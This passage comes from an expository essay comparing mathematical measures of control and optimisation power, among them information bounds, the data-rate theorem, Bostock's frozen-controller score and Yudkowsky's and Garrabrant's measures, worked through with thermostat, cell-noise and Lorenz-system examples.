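where O is what the regulator observes. The starting distribution is the same on both sides. To prove the inequality, consider the observation, action and outcome together. The regulator and its copy differ only in whether the action depends on the observation, so the relative entropy of the whole combination is exactly I(O;A). Looking at the outcome alone discards information and can't increase the relative entropy.

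In the building with two switches, the blind copy presses each switch half the time, whichever one works. It therefore brings every room to target with probability 1/2, while the sighted regulator always does. The relative entropy is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which equals the information used. For the player who sees four bits in the original guessing game, the measure gives 1.64 bits. This is a better lower limit than the 1.17 bits from Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, but still well below 4.

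*Do-Divergence* applies the result to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a small door in a container of gas. The demon opens the door only for molecules moving right, so they all end up on that side. A demon that opened and closed the door without looking would leave each molecule equally likely to be on either side. For n molecules, the sorted arrangement differs from the unsorted one by about n bits, so the demon's actions must carry at least that much information about the molecules.

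This baseline is easier to justify than one that covers every imaginable start, and a tester can produce it by recording a regulator's actions and replaying them on other days. But relative entropy measures how much the outcomes differ from the baseline, not how good they are. In the wrap-around room, a pump that gathered the deviations onto 3 and −4 would score the same 2 bits as one that gathered them onto 0 and 1.

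### Measuring distance from a goal

An extension of the theorem from 2026 puts the target back in. The tester specifies a goal distribution g, which states how likely each outcome should be for each starting state. A policy's loss L is the relative entropy of the goal from the outcomes the policy produces, averaged over the starting states. It is zero if the policy produces exactly the desired distribution. The result is

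L_blind − L ≤ I(X;A) + a correction term

where L_blind is the smallest loss that any blind policy can achieve from the actual starting distribution. The correction is at most a multiple of √L, and the multiple depends on how likely each starting state is. For a policy that meets its goal perfectly, the correction is zero and the mutual information must be at least L_blind.

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and someone succeeds by going out with an umbrella when it is raining and without one when it isn't. Staying at home counts as a failure. The best blind policy is to go out every day and toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella. It succeeds half the time in either weather, so L_blind = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time in either weather has a loss of −log₂ 0.99, or 0.014 bits.

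Without the correction term, the policy would need at least 0.986 bits of information. But someone who reads the weather correctly 99 times in 100 and acts on the reading achieves this success rate with only 0.919 bits, the same as the crude temperature sensor described earlier. The correction therefore has to be at least about 0.07 bits here, and a better proof could not remove it.

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem doesn't show that the policy used any information in this case. The weather has 1 bit of entropy and the policy's outcome (success or failure) has 0.08 bits, so the policy removes 0.92 bits. Staying at home every day removes the full bit, because failure is then certain.

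A repair example shows the difference with more states. Suppose a machine has six equally likely faults and a technician has five possible repairs. One repair fixes two of the faults, and each of the others fixes one. The goal is to fix the machine every time. The best blind policy uses the double repair a third of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, which gives

L_blind = ⅓ log₂ 3 + ⅔ log₂ 6 = 2.25 bits

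A technician who always chooses the right repair must therefore have at least 2.25 bits of information about the fault, which is exactly the amount the choice of repair reveals. If the outcome is recorded as "fixed" or "not fixed", the older theorem gives a lower bound of only 0.26 bits. This is the difference between the log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits of entropy the technician removes and the 2.32 bits a blind policy can remove. The blind policy removes that much when it always tries the same single-fault repair and the machine only ever has one of the other five faults. Every attempt then fails, so the outcome is perfectly predictable.

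A tester can calculate L_blind without considering every possible starting distribution. A standard procedure starts with equal probabilities for all actions, then repeatedly raises the probability of those that reduce the loss most. With m actions, the loss after k rounds is within (log₂ m)/k bits of the minimum. For the repairs, the starting loss is 2.32 bits, and one round lowers it to 2.25.

The goal can also be a spread-out distribution. A poker player needs to bluff at unpredictable moments, so good play has high entropy. That unpredictability would lower the player's score on Touchette and Lloyd's measure, but here it is part of the goal. The disadvantage of this measure is that the tester has to know the goal, which for an animal means finding the controlled variable first.

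### Information needed over time

These results cover one action, but a thermostat acts again and again. The information from successive readings doesn't simply add up, because a second reading may repeat most of the first. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, give the entropy reduction due to information over M steps as

I(X₁;A₁) + I(X₂;A₂|A₁) + … + I(X_M;A_M|A₁, …, A_{M−1})

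Each term counts only the information an action gives about the current state beyond what earlier actions gave. If the deviation in the wrap-around room stayed the same and the sensor reported the same pair twice, the second report would add nothing.

For an unstable system, new uncertainty keeps appearing, and the regulator needs a steady flow of information to keep up. The *data-rate theorem*, which control theorists established in several versions around 2000, gives the minimum rate. Suppose the deviation follows

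x_next = λx + u + w

where u is the regulator's response and w a disturbance. The number λ is the system's eigenvalue, the factor by which a deviation grows in each step if nothing opposes it. If a sensor sends R bits per step, the regulator can keep the deviation within a fixed range only if

R > log₂ |λ|

To see why, let λ = 3 and let w be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 °C. If the deviation lies in a known interval of width d, a report of R bits narrows the interval to width d/2^R. Over the next step, the instability triples this width and the disturbance adds 1, so the new width is 3d/2^R + 1.

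| Bits per step | What happens to the width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | grows by at least half in every step, without limit |
| 2 | settles at 4 °C |
| 3 | settles at 1.6 °C |

The threshold is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Below it, a stronger heater doesn't help, because the regulator has too little information about the room's temperature to choose the right response. The theorem assumes an unlimited actuator, so it complements the earlier results on the largest tolerable disturbance, which assumed perfect information.

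If a system has several variables, the required rate is the sum of log₂ |λ| over all the eigenvalues with magnitude greater than 1. For eigenvalues of 1.5, 2 and 0.8, the rate is 0.58 + 1 = 1.58 bits per step, since the stable eigenvalue, 0.8, adds nothing. The room without walls has λ = 1, so any rate above zero is enough. The chemical tank, whose deviations grow by 10.5% per hour, needs more than 0.144 bits per hour, or one "too warm" or "too cold" report at least every 6.9 hours. These figures are the minimum for keeping the deviation bounded, and keeping it small takes a higher rate.

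Touchette and Lloyd reached a similar conclusion for chaotic systems, in which small differences grow exponentially. Their example is the logistic map, a formula that repeatedly turns a number x between 0 and 1 into rx(1 − x). With r = 3.7825, the value 0.7355 maps to itself, but a small deviation from it grows by a factor of 1.78 each step. The controller makes small changes to r to hold x there. By the data-rate theorem, it needs more than log₂ 1.78 = 0.83 bits per step. In their simulation, Touchette and Lloyd switched the controller on at step 50, and it held x near the target until they switched it off at step 150. The chaos then returned at once.

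### Noise in cells

How much additional information helps depends on what the tester measures. Cao and Feito discuss the feedback flashing ratchet, a device that turns the random motion of tiny particles into a one-way flow by switching a force on and off. With I bits of information per step, feedback can increase the device's power output by at most an amount proportional to I. It can increase the flow of particles by at most an amount proportional to √I, so doubling the maximum increase in flow requires four times as much information.

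Cells face a harsher limit. A cell makes and loses molecules one at a time, at random moments, so the number of any one kind fluctuates. Feedback can steady the number by adjusting production, but it depends on signalling molecules that the cell also makes at random moments. In 2010, Lestas, Vinnicombe and Paulsson proved that the smallest possible standard deviation falls only with the fourth root of the number of signalling events. Halving the standard deviation therefore takes about 16 times as many events, whatever form the feedback takes.

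The fourth root comes from two limits that act together. Let F be the variance of the number of molecules, divided by what it would be without feedback. If the signals carry C nats of information during the average lifetime of a molecule, F is at least 1/(1 + C). For large C, this alone would make the standard deviation fall with the square root of the information. But the signals carry information only because the number of molecules varies. As control improves, the number varies less and each signalling event reveals less about it. If the cell makes r signalling molecules for each molecule it controls, at a rate proportional to the number present, C is at most rF. Combining the two limits gives

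F ≥ 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4r))

| Standard deviation, compared with no feedback | Signalling events needed per controlled molecule |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12 |
| 1/4 | 240 |
| 1/10 | 9,900 |
| 1/20 | 159,600 |

Lestas and colleagues found evidence that cells use large amounts of signalling when accuracy matters. Some regulatory genes produce tens of thousands of transcripts, the working copies of a gene, in each cell cycle. A biologist who saw only the steady number of molecules could not tell how much signalling kept it steady.

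Suppressing noise can reduce a cell's responsiveness as well as require more signalling. Kong and Liu (2026), in *A fundamental trade-off among noise suppression, response sensitivity and speed*, show that feedback can't suppress a cell's internal noise beyond a certain point without making the cell respond less strongly or more slowly to outside signals. A test that measured only steadiness would therefore give the highest score to a cell that had partly lost its ability to respond.

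## Freezing the controller to see how much variation it removes

The information measures need a probability distribution over starting states, and changing the distribution changes the score. In 2022 J Bostock, who writes on agent foundations, proposed a measure that needs only one history of a system and two slightly altered copies of it. It uses the frozen baseline from the earlier list, in which the controller repeats its old behaviour whatever happens. The tester does the following:

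1. Run the system, and record what the controller does and where the variable of interest ends up.
2. Start again with one variable nudged slightly, let everything respond, and see how far the final value has moved.
3. Repeat the nudged run, but make the controller do exactly what it did in the first run, and see how far the final value has moved this time.
4. Divide the change in step 2 by the change in step 3, and take minus the logarithm.

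Suppose a tester starts the heated room 0.1 °C warmer than before. After three hours, the working regulator has reduced the difference to 0.005 °C. The frozen regulator replays its old output and leaves the whole 0.1 °C. The ratio of the first difference to the second is 0.05, so the score is −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 nats. The score is positive when the controller removes variation and negative when it adds some.

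As the nudge shrinks, the two changes become derivatives. Bostock's 2023 summary of the work gives the score as

Op = −log [ (df/dn with A responding) / (df/dn with A frozen) ]

where n is the variable nudged, f is the later variable and A is the controller. The formula needs no probabilities because both derivatives describe a single history and its closest neighbours. It needs no preference ordering either, since it records how strongly f depends on n and not which values of f anyone wants. A thermostat that holds a room at 15 °C therefore scores the same as one that holds it equally firmly at 20 °C.

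Bostock's first attempt compared the entropy of the whole system one step later with what it would be if the controller's state were independent of the room's. The comparison needed a starting probability distribution, and Bostock abandoned it after failing to make it work for a continuous thermostat.

The two nudged runs match two causal effects that Pearl (2013) distinguishes in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. Letting everything respond gives the total effect of the nudge. Freezing the controller gives the natural direct effect, which is what the nudge would do if the variables in between kept the values they would have had without it. Pearl warns that measuring the natural direct effect for an individual means testing the same individual twice, which is rarely feasible with people. It is feasible for a heater in a test chamber that can repeat the weather and replay a recording of the heater's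 output. Doing the same with an animal would require the experimenter to take over its muscles.

### The unlimited thermostat

Bostock's first example is a thermostat with no limit on its output. If R is the room's temperature and T is the thermostat's reading of the error, then at each step

T_t = R_{t−1} − 25

R_t = R_{t−1} − kT_{t−1}

The room starts at 35 °C and approaches 25 °C. With strength k = 0.01, Bostock's simulation gives a score of about 10 nats after 1,000 steps. Doubling k to 0.02 roughly doubles the score.

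Both figures follow from the equations. Let e_t be the difference in room temperature between the nudged run and the original. Subtracting one run from the other gives

e_t = e_{t−1} − ke_{t−2}

The target of 25 °C no longer appears. The solutions are combinations of powers λᵗ, where λ² = λ − k. For k = 0.01, the two values of λ are 0.9899 and 0.0101. Powers of the smaller value quickly become negligible, so the difference shrinks by about 1% per step, leaving 0.0039% after 1,000 steps. With the thermostat frozen, the whole difference remains. The score is therefore −ln 0.000039, or 10.1 nats. For k = 0.02, the larger λ is 0.9796 and the score is 20.6 nats. For small k, the score is close to k times the number of steps.

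Bostock then added a regular temperature swing to the room. The score stayed the same even when the swing was enormous, because the same swing occurs in every run and the subtraction removes it. Passive stability also cancels. If the heated room's walls pull the temperature back by 0.1 °C per hour for each degree of deviation, a nudge shrinks in three hours to e^−3.3 of its original size with the regulator responding and to e^−0.3 with it frozen. The ratio is e^−3, so the regulator scores 3 nats, as it did without the walls.

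Freezing a linear controller removes the feedback's response to the nudge, so for a nudge that oscillates at a fixed frequency, the score is −ln|S|, where |S| is the ratio in Bode's theorem. The underfloor heating with the sharper control law scores about 2.0 nats against a daily cycle and −0.6 nats against a four-hour cycle.

A regulator can also get a positive score while failing to control the system. In the chemical tank, deviations grow by themselves at a rate of 0.1 per hour, and a weak regulator with k = 0.05 only halves that rate. After 20 hours, a deviation has grown to 2.7 times its original size with the regulator responding and 7.4 times with it frozen. The regulator therefore scores 1 nat, even though the temperature is still moving away from its target. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, gives a less obvious case, a loop whose output follows a change of target smoothly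 but grows without limit after a push on the process itself. If the push is brief, the controller's score settles at ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the deviation keeps growing.

### Why a heater at full output scores zero

Bostock's second thermostat has a limited heat output, as real heaters do. Its output rises in proportion to the error inside a band around the target and stays at its maximum outside the band. When the heater is at its maximum, a slightly colder room gets no extra heat, so a responding heater and a frozen one do the same thing. The ratio is therefore 1, and the thermostat's score is zero.

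Under a disturbance of −3 °C per hour in the heated room, a nudge given at the start shrinks to a third of its size by the time the heater saturates, then stops shrinking, so the score stays at ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats however long the cold lasts. For a nudge given after the heater saturates, the score is zero, as it would be with the heater off, even though the heater is still preventing most of the cooling.

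Comparing the small and large heaters shows what affects the score. The table gives how fast each heater's score grows, in nats per hour, after a nudge made either once the room has settled or once the heater has saturated.

| Disturbance (°C per hour) | Heater with limit 0.6 | Heater with limit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 |

The two heaters get the same score on the mild day, although one is 3.3 times as powerful as the other. The score measures how sharply the output responds to a small change at that moment, not how much the heater is doing or how much more it could do.

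### Getting the heater's power back

To fix this, Bostock adds up the effect over many starting temperatures. Let p be the limit on the heater's output and b the distance from the target to either edge of the band. Inside the band, the output then changes by p/b per degree. Suppose there are no walls and no weather.

A room that starts inside the band stays inside it. After t hours a nudge has shrunk by a factor of e^(−pt/b), and the score is pt/b. The band is 2b wide, so integrating the score across it gives

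2b × pt/b = 2pt

This is proportional to the heater's power and doesn't depend on the width of the band. A narrower band gives a higher score over fewer starting temperatures, and the two effects cancel.

The total depends on the band's width again if the tester includes starting points outside the band. A room that starts s degrees beyond the edge takes s/p hours to reach it, and the score grows only in the time that remains, reaching (pt − s)/b. Integrating this score over starting points on both sides of the band, out to the farthest from which the room can reach the band in time, adds (pt)²/b, which brings the total to 2pt + (pt)²/b.

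Bostock does include points outside the band. The target is 25 °C and the band runs from 24 to 26 °C, but the integral covers starting temperatures from 5 to 45 °C. This doesn't cause the problem because Bostock instead integrates 1 − C, the fraction of the nudge that the controller removes, where C is the ratio before taking the logarithm. The table shows both integrals over both ranges, with t = 10.

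| Limit p | Half-width b | Score, inside the band | Score, 5 to 45 °C | 1 − C, inside the band | 1 − C, 5 to 45 °C | Bostock's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 120 | 2 | 20 | 19.961 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 220 | 1 | 20 | 19.611 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 35 | 2 | 10 | 9.980 |

Each integral gives 2pt over one range and fails over the other. Bostock's values fall slightly short of 20 and 10, probably because the simulation runs the room in steps.

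The integral of 1 − C here is the amount by which the range of temperatures has narrowed. With p = 1, a room that starts at 45 °C cools at full power to 35 °C in ten hours, and one that starts at 5 °C warms to 15 °C, so the range shrinks from 40 degrees to 20. What happens near the target doesn't affect either end of the range, so the integral doesn't depend on the width of the band. The logarithm is a problem because, as the band narrows towards a plain switch between full heating and full cooling, the score for rooms that reach the target grows without limit, while 1 − C never exceeds 1.

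Over ten hours the integral gives 40 degrees for the large heater in the heated room and 12 for the small one, the same ratio as their limits. A steady disturbance doesn't change these figures if the range of starting temperatures is wide enough, so the integral measures available power. If the range is too narrow, it measures the range instead. When all the starting temperatures are within 5 degrees of the target, their spread can shrink by at most 10 degrees, and both heaters would score almost exactly that.

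In the walled room, the large heater's integral over ten hours rises from 40 to about 69 degrees, because the walls bring more distant starting temperatures into the band. That figure counts degrees at the start. If the tester counts degrees at the end, after the walls have shrunk all differences, the heater has removed about 25. Bostock acknowledges that it is awkward to compare a spread of temperatures at one time with a spread at another, particularly in systems that compress themselves, such as water going down a plughole. The ratio C avoids this comparison because both of its changes occur in the same final variable, but integrating over starting points reintroduces it.

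### The Lorenz system

Bostock also tried the measure on a system that nobody designed to control anything. Edward Lorenz introduced it in 1963 as a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere. In the standard form, given by Eroglu, Lamb and Pereira (2017), in *Synchronization of Chaos*, the equations are

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = X(ρ − Z) − Y

dZ/dt = XY − βZ

with σ = 10 and β = 8/3. Bostock's text has the sign of the first equation reversed. That version would move away from zero where Bostock reports all three variables settling there, so the simulations presumably used the standard form.

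When ρ is below 1, every history ends at zero. Bostock set ρ to 0.8, treated X as the controller and nudged the starting value of Y, and the scores were negative. Bostock found the mathematics hard to interpret, but the calculation is short near zero. If X is frozen, a nudge to Y decays as e^−t. If X responds, a higher Y raises X, which raises Y again, so the nudge decays at a rate of only 0.185. After five units of time, 37% of the nudge remains when X responds and 0.7% when X is frozen, so the score is −4.0 nats.

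This is a point in the measure's favour. The system returns to zero after any disturbance, but X slows the return. A tester who looked only at the return might credit X with causing it.

Nudging Z caused a worse problem because, for a short time, the change with X responding and the change with X frozen had opposite signs. This made their ratio negative and its logarithm complex. Ordinary heaters can produce the same result by overshooting. In the room with underfloor heating and k = 1, a nudge that initially warms the room leaves it colder than in the original run after about 2.4 hours, because the floor is still reacting to the earlier warmth. When the temperature crosses that of the original run, the ratio is zero and the score is infinite. Taking the absolute value of the ratio, as Bostock does in one version of the formula, removes the complex numbers but not the infinite score. It also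 gives the same score to a controller that halves a nudge and one that turns it into an error half as large in the opposite direction.

With ρ = 28 the system is chaotic, and Bostock's scores fluctuated wildly while drifting downwards. Results that Eroglu and colleagues report for a different purpose explain both. They estimate that neighbouring histories diverge as e^(0.906t) on average when the system runs freely. They also consider a copy of the system in which X is replaced by the X of the original, which is exactly what freezing X does. If ΔY and ΔZ are the remaining differences, then

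d/dt ½(ΔY² + ΔZ²) = −ΔY² − βΔZ²

The right-hand side is always negative, so the differences shrink at least as fast as e^−t. The top of Bostock's ratio grows while the bottom shrinks, so the score must fall by at least 1.9 nats per unit of time on average. The score fluctuates because X also makes ΔY and ΔZ rotate into each other, so each repeatedly passes through zero. Whenever one does so in either run, the score for that variable rises or falls sharply.

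When Bostock froze X for only the first ten units of time, the score stopped drifting, as it should if a controller with limited time to act can have only a limited effect. In a second check, smaller nudges gave much the same scores as larger ones, although longer simulations needed smaller nudges. At the divergence rate above, a nudge of 10⁻⁵ takes 15 units of time to grow to about 10, which is comparable with the system's own swings. After that, it no longer approximates a derivative. Making the nudge ten times smaller adds only another 2.5 units.

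The score is therefore defined under chaos, but a single reading of it is nearly worthless. A tester could report the average drift instead.

### Knowledge, power and something like a utility function

Bostock claims that the measure reflects how much a controller knows, how powerful it is and, roughly, what it wants. The claim about knowledge is the most secure, because if nothing in the controller depends on the nudged variable, freezing the controller changes nothing and the score is zero. A nonzero score therefore means that information about the nudge reached the controller.

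However, the size of the score doesn't measure an amount of information, because two thermostats with the same sensor can have any scores at all, depending on how sharply they respond. A very small nudge can also fail to detect information that the controller has. Suppose a thermostat reads to the nearest 0.1 °C and the room is resting on target in calm weather. It doesn't register a nudge of 0.01 °C and scores zero, although it would counter a nudge of 0.5 °C. The tester should therefore make the nudge larger than the sensor's smallest step.

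Unlike mutual information and empowerment, the score detects crossed wires. If the heat pump in the heated room cools when it should heat, a nudge grows as eᵗ instead of shrinking, and the score is −1 nat per hour instead of 1.

The claim about power depends on which version of the measure one uses. In the first thermostat, k sets both how sharply the thermostat responds and how much heat it delivers, so doubling k looks like fitting a bigger heater. Once the heater has a limit, these become separate properties, and the score at a single point depends on the sharpness of the response, while only the integral depends on the limit.

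The third claim is that the score looks like the second derivative of the controller's utility function, a function that gives a higher number to outcomes the controller prefers. Bostock offers this as an impression from simple systems, but for one kind of regulator it is easy to derive, apart from a minus sign. Suppose the regulator moves the temperature uphill on a utility function U, at a speed equal to the slope:

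dx/dt = U′(x)

A small nudge then grows or shrinks at the rate U″(x), and the score increases by −U″(x) per hour. For U = −x²/2, the score increases by 1 nat per hour, as in the heated room.

Adding 5x to this U moves its peak from 0 to 5 degrees without changing the second derivative, U″, so the score measures how firmly the regulator holds a target but not what the target is. A heater already running at full power also looks as if its utility function has become a straight line, even if the occupants mind each further degree of cold more than the last. Bostock's claim partly allows for this, since it covers only regions where the controller has roughly the same power and knowledge throughout.

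Bostock goes further and suggests that high-scoring histories tend to be good for the controller. An ordinary thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C and does nothing within that range is a counterexample. It scores zero at 22 °C, when the temperature is fine, and more than zero when the room is slightly too warm.

*Differential Optimization Reframes and Generalizes Utility-Maximization*, a follow-up from December 2023, focuses on which earlier variables give high or low scores rather than on the size of the score. Some variables lose their influence on the future because of the controller, as the weather does in a well-heated room. Others, which the essay calls utility-like, have influence only through the controller, as a thermostat's dial does. Turning the dial up by a degree warms the room if the regulator responds and does nothing if the regulator is frozen, so the ratio is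 infinite and the score is minus infinity. A very low score can therefore mean either that a controller is carrying out an instruction or that it is making a disturbance worse.

A commenter objected to the word "utility" because a list of what a system responds to doesn't reveal what it wants. Both teams in a football match, for example, respond to the position of the ball but want different things done with it. The reply was that the ball's position is one of the variables that lose their influence, since the players drive the ball towards the goal from wherever it is, and that the position of the goal is the utility-like variable for both teams. This is right about the ball but doesn't answer the objection, because one team wants the ball in that goal and the other wants it kept out. The essay also conjectures that an AI can be aligned only if its utility-like variables include its creators,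 but an AI that found out what its creators wanted and did the opposite would also meet that condition.

The measure also does not identify which part of the system is the controller. The follow-up essay suggests starting with a large part of the system and moving pieces out one at a time to see which ones matter, but it does not settle the question. The choice matters because any influence that opposes the nudge gets a positive score, whether or not it involves sensing. If the tester freezes the heat flow through the walls instead of the thermostat, the walls score 0.1 nats per hour.

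In one of Pearl's examples, a contraceptive pill may cause blood clots directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which can cause clots too. Suppose that in some population the pill directly causes three extra cases and prevents two by preventing pregnancies. The direct effect is then three cases and the total effect is one, so pregnancy, treated as the controller, scores ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats. That is as much as the heater scored in the storm, although pregnancy does not regulate blood clots.

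## Scoring an outcome by how unlikely it was without the system

Unlike Bostock's score, Yudkowsky's measure depends on which outcomes count as good. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome without the system. The score of an outcome x is

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

where P is the default probability. If eight outcomes are equally likely by default, the best scores 3 bits, the second best 2 bits and the worst zero. Each further bit halves the share of default outcomes that would have been as good, so 20 bits means a result that would otherwise happen about once in a million times.

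In the first version, Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008), the tester could count the possible states, which makes the score depend on how many there are. A program that always prints the lowest number it can scores 33 bits if its printer has room for ten digits and 66 bits if it has room for twenty, although the task is no harder. A commenter on mattmacdermott's essay pointed out that if the list of outcomes includes a vast number of ways to break the laws of physics, every system that obeys those laws gets an enormous score. *Measuring Optimization Power*, published a month after the first version, instead uses the probabilities of outcomes without optimisation. Impossible outcomes then have probability zero and no longer raise the score, but someone still has to decide what the printer would have printed without the program.

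Unlike Shannon's information, scores for independent outcomes add up only in special cases. Suppose two rooms each have eight equally likely outcomes, worth 0 to 7 points, and combined outcomes are ranked by total points. Getting the best outcome in both rooms has a default probability of 1/64 and scores 6 bits, the sum of the 3 bits it scores in each room alone. The second-best outcome scores 2 bits in either room alone, but getting it in both scores only 3.4 bits, not 4, because 5 points in one room and 7 in the other give the same total.

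### The heated room in two climates

Suppose that each night a steady disturbance changes the temperature of the room without walls at a rate equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1 °C per hour. After ten hours without a regulator, the room is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 °C too cold to 10 °C too warm. The occupants are equally satisfied with any final temperature within half a degree of the set temperature. This band is 1 °C wide and the full range is 20 °C, so the chance of satisfying them without a regulator is 1/20. A regulator with the large heater and the sharper control law, k = 2, always satisfies them, so it scores log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits.

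In a gentler climate, where the pushes range from −0.1 to 0.1 °C per hour, the unregulated room's temperature spreads over only 2 °C. The band covers half of that range, so the same regulator scores 1 bit for keeping the temperature within it. The score is lower because it measures the power the regulator exercises, and this climate requires little. Here are the average scores for both heaters under the same control law.

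| Range of pushes (°C per hour) | Heater with limit 0.6 | Heater with limit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| −1 to 1 | 2.7 bits | 4.3 bits |

In the harsher climate, the small heater keeps the temperature within the band on 62% of nights and scores zero on the others. A tester can measure available power by widening the range of pushes until the average score stops rising. The large heater's average peaks at 4.3 bits, at 1 °C per hour, and the small one's at 3.6 bits, at about 0.62 °C per hour. Beyond those points, failures lower the average faster than the harsher climate raises the score for a successful night. Each peak is log₂ 20w, where w is the largest push the regulator can withstand all night. The peak score therefore gives the same information as w, which is simpler to measure.

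The difference between the climates also depends on how finely the occupants rank temperatures. If they always prefer a temperature closer to the target, the regulator averages 5.8 bits in both climates, because it always reduces the room's deviation to a twentieth of what it would have been. Hitting the target exactly would score infinitely many bits. A room with no regulator averages 1.4 bits, since some nights end up close to the target by luck. Subtracting those 1.4 bits leaves 4.3 bits in either climate.

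### When a ranking is not enough

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a house can end the winter with burst pipes, slightly cool rooms or perfect rooms, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, and each is equally likely without a regulator. A reliable regulator always produces slightly cool rooms, while an erratic one produces burst pipes half the time and perfect rooms the other half. Expected utility is the average utility, weighted by probability.

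| System | Expected utility | Average of Yudkowsky's score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable regulator | 3 | 0.58 |
| No regulator | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| Erratic regulator | 2 | 0.79 |

The reliable regulator scores −log₂ (2/3) = 0.58 bits, because two of the three default outcomes are at least as good as slightly cool rooms. The erratic one scores log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits half the time and zero otherwise, which averages 0.79 bits. The score ranks the three systems in the reverse order of their expected utility.

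The utilities and the two regulators' probabilities come from an August 2023 follow-up to mattmacdermott's essay. One defence is that utilities don't matter here. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, argues that optimisation is movement up a ranking, and that only agents choosing between gambles need to know how far apart the outcomes are. This is consistent, but a tester comparing regulators that sometimes fail is also choosing between gambles, so the ranking alone isn't enough.

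There have been several attempts to add utilities. mattmacdermott considers replacing the share of default probability with a share of default utility, measured upwards from the worst outcome. Perfect rooms then supply 4/7 of the total and score 0.81 bits. But adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening changes the score, which it shouldn't. With an impossible outcome of utility −1,000 on the list, perfect rooms score 1.58 bits, the same as under Yudkowsky's original measure. The score rises, although the essay says that adding such an outcome can push it as low as one likes.

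Wentworth showed that any utility function can be converted into a probability distribution, so that maximising expected utility amounts to making outcomes take few bits to describe in a code based on that distribution. mattmacdermott works through the algebra and finds that each extra bit is just one extra unit of utility, so the bits don't give optimisation a natural unit. Doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits without changing anyone's preferences.

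### Six requirements that restate expected utility

The follow-up approaches the problem from the other end, by listing what a good measure should do. It compares the distribution of outcomes that an action produces with the default distribution, and has six formal requirements:

1. A small change in the probabilities or utilities changes the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
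3. Adding the same number to every utility also leaves it unchanged.
4. The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility at its default level.
5. An action with higher expected utility has a higher score.
6. Choosing between two actions at random scores the average of their scores, weighted by the chance of choosing each.

The second and third requirements are included because the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. The sixth makes it possible to score each outcome separately and then average the scores. A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure should be interesting and not behave strangely.

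Yudkowsky's measure meets the second, third and sixth criteria. It fails the fourth and fifth, as the table of regulators shows, and it also fails the first. If burst pipes had a utility of 2.99, the reliable regulator would still score 0.58 bits. At a utility of 3, its score would drop to zero, because every default outcome would be as good as slightly cool rooms.

A measure meets all six formal requirements only if it has the form

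score = (expected utility with the action − default expected utility) / c

where c is a positive number that may depend on the default distribution and the utilities but not on the action. The proof is short. By the sixth requirement, the score is an average of values attached to the individual outcomes. By the fifth, those values rank every gamble in the same order as the utilities do. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern says that two sets of values can do this only if they differ by a change of zero and unit. The fourth requirement fixes the zero, so only the unit, c, remains open.

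In the heated room, if comfort falls in proportion to the error, such a score is the number of degrees of error the regulator removes, divided by a constant. That figure is usable, but it isn't a new concept in the way that Shannon's information was. The result doesn't quite rule out an interesting measure, since "interesting" has no definition and c could depend on the default distribution in some revealing way. A commenter on the earlier essay suggested setting c to the standard deviation of utility under the default distribution. This is 1.70 in the example with the pipes, so the reliable regulator scores 0.39 and the erratic one −0.20. Both scores are still expected utilities in new units, but the new units let a tester compare households that rate their comfort on different scales.

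### The least change that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in agent foundations, proposed a measure that gives up the sixth requirement and keeps the other five. It starts with the relative entropy of the default distribution from some other distribution, as a measure of how far apart they are. The score for an action is the smallest change to the default distribution that would produce at least as much expected utility:

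score = the minimum of D(p‖p′), over all p′ with expected utility at least as high as the action's

where p is the default distribution. If the action makes things worse, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest change to the action's own distribution that would bring expected utility back to the default level.

The proposal calls the size of this change "disturbance". Here the word refers to the actor's own effect on the world, which is nearly the reverse of its meaning in control theory.

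For the reliable regulator, the nearest distribution to the default with the same expected utility of 3 gives burst pipes a probability of 1/6, cool rooms 1/3 and perfect rooms 1/2. Its distance from the default is 0.14 bits. Having no regulator scores zero and the erratic regulator scores −0.02 bits, so all three are now in the right order. The reliable regulator's consistency does not in itself raise its score. The regulator changes the distribution far more than an expected utility of 3 requires, and the excess counts as wasted effort under Garrabrant's measure.

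With only two outcomes, success and failure, there is no minimum to search for. If success has a default probability of q and the system raises it to r, then

score = q log₂ (q/r) + (1 − q) log₂ ((1 − q)/(1 − r))

The table uses a default probability of 1/2. Its last column shows what happens if the two distributions in the relative entropy change places.

| Chance of success with the system | Yudkowsky (average bits) | Garrabrant (bits) | Garrabrant, distributions swapped (bits) |
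|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.92 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 3.98 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

Garrabrant's score grows without limit as success becomes certain. The relative entropy D(p‖p′) is the average evidence against p′ from a default outcome. If p′ rules out failure, a single failure refutes it, and failures do happen by default. A regulator that always holds its band would therefore score infinitely many bits in both climates. Swapping the distributions to get D(p′‖p) gives 4.3 bits and 1 bit again.

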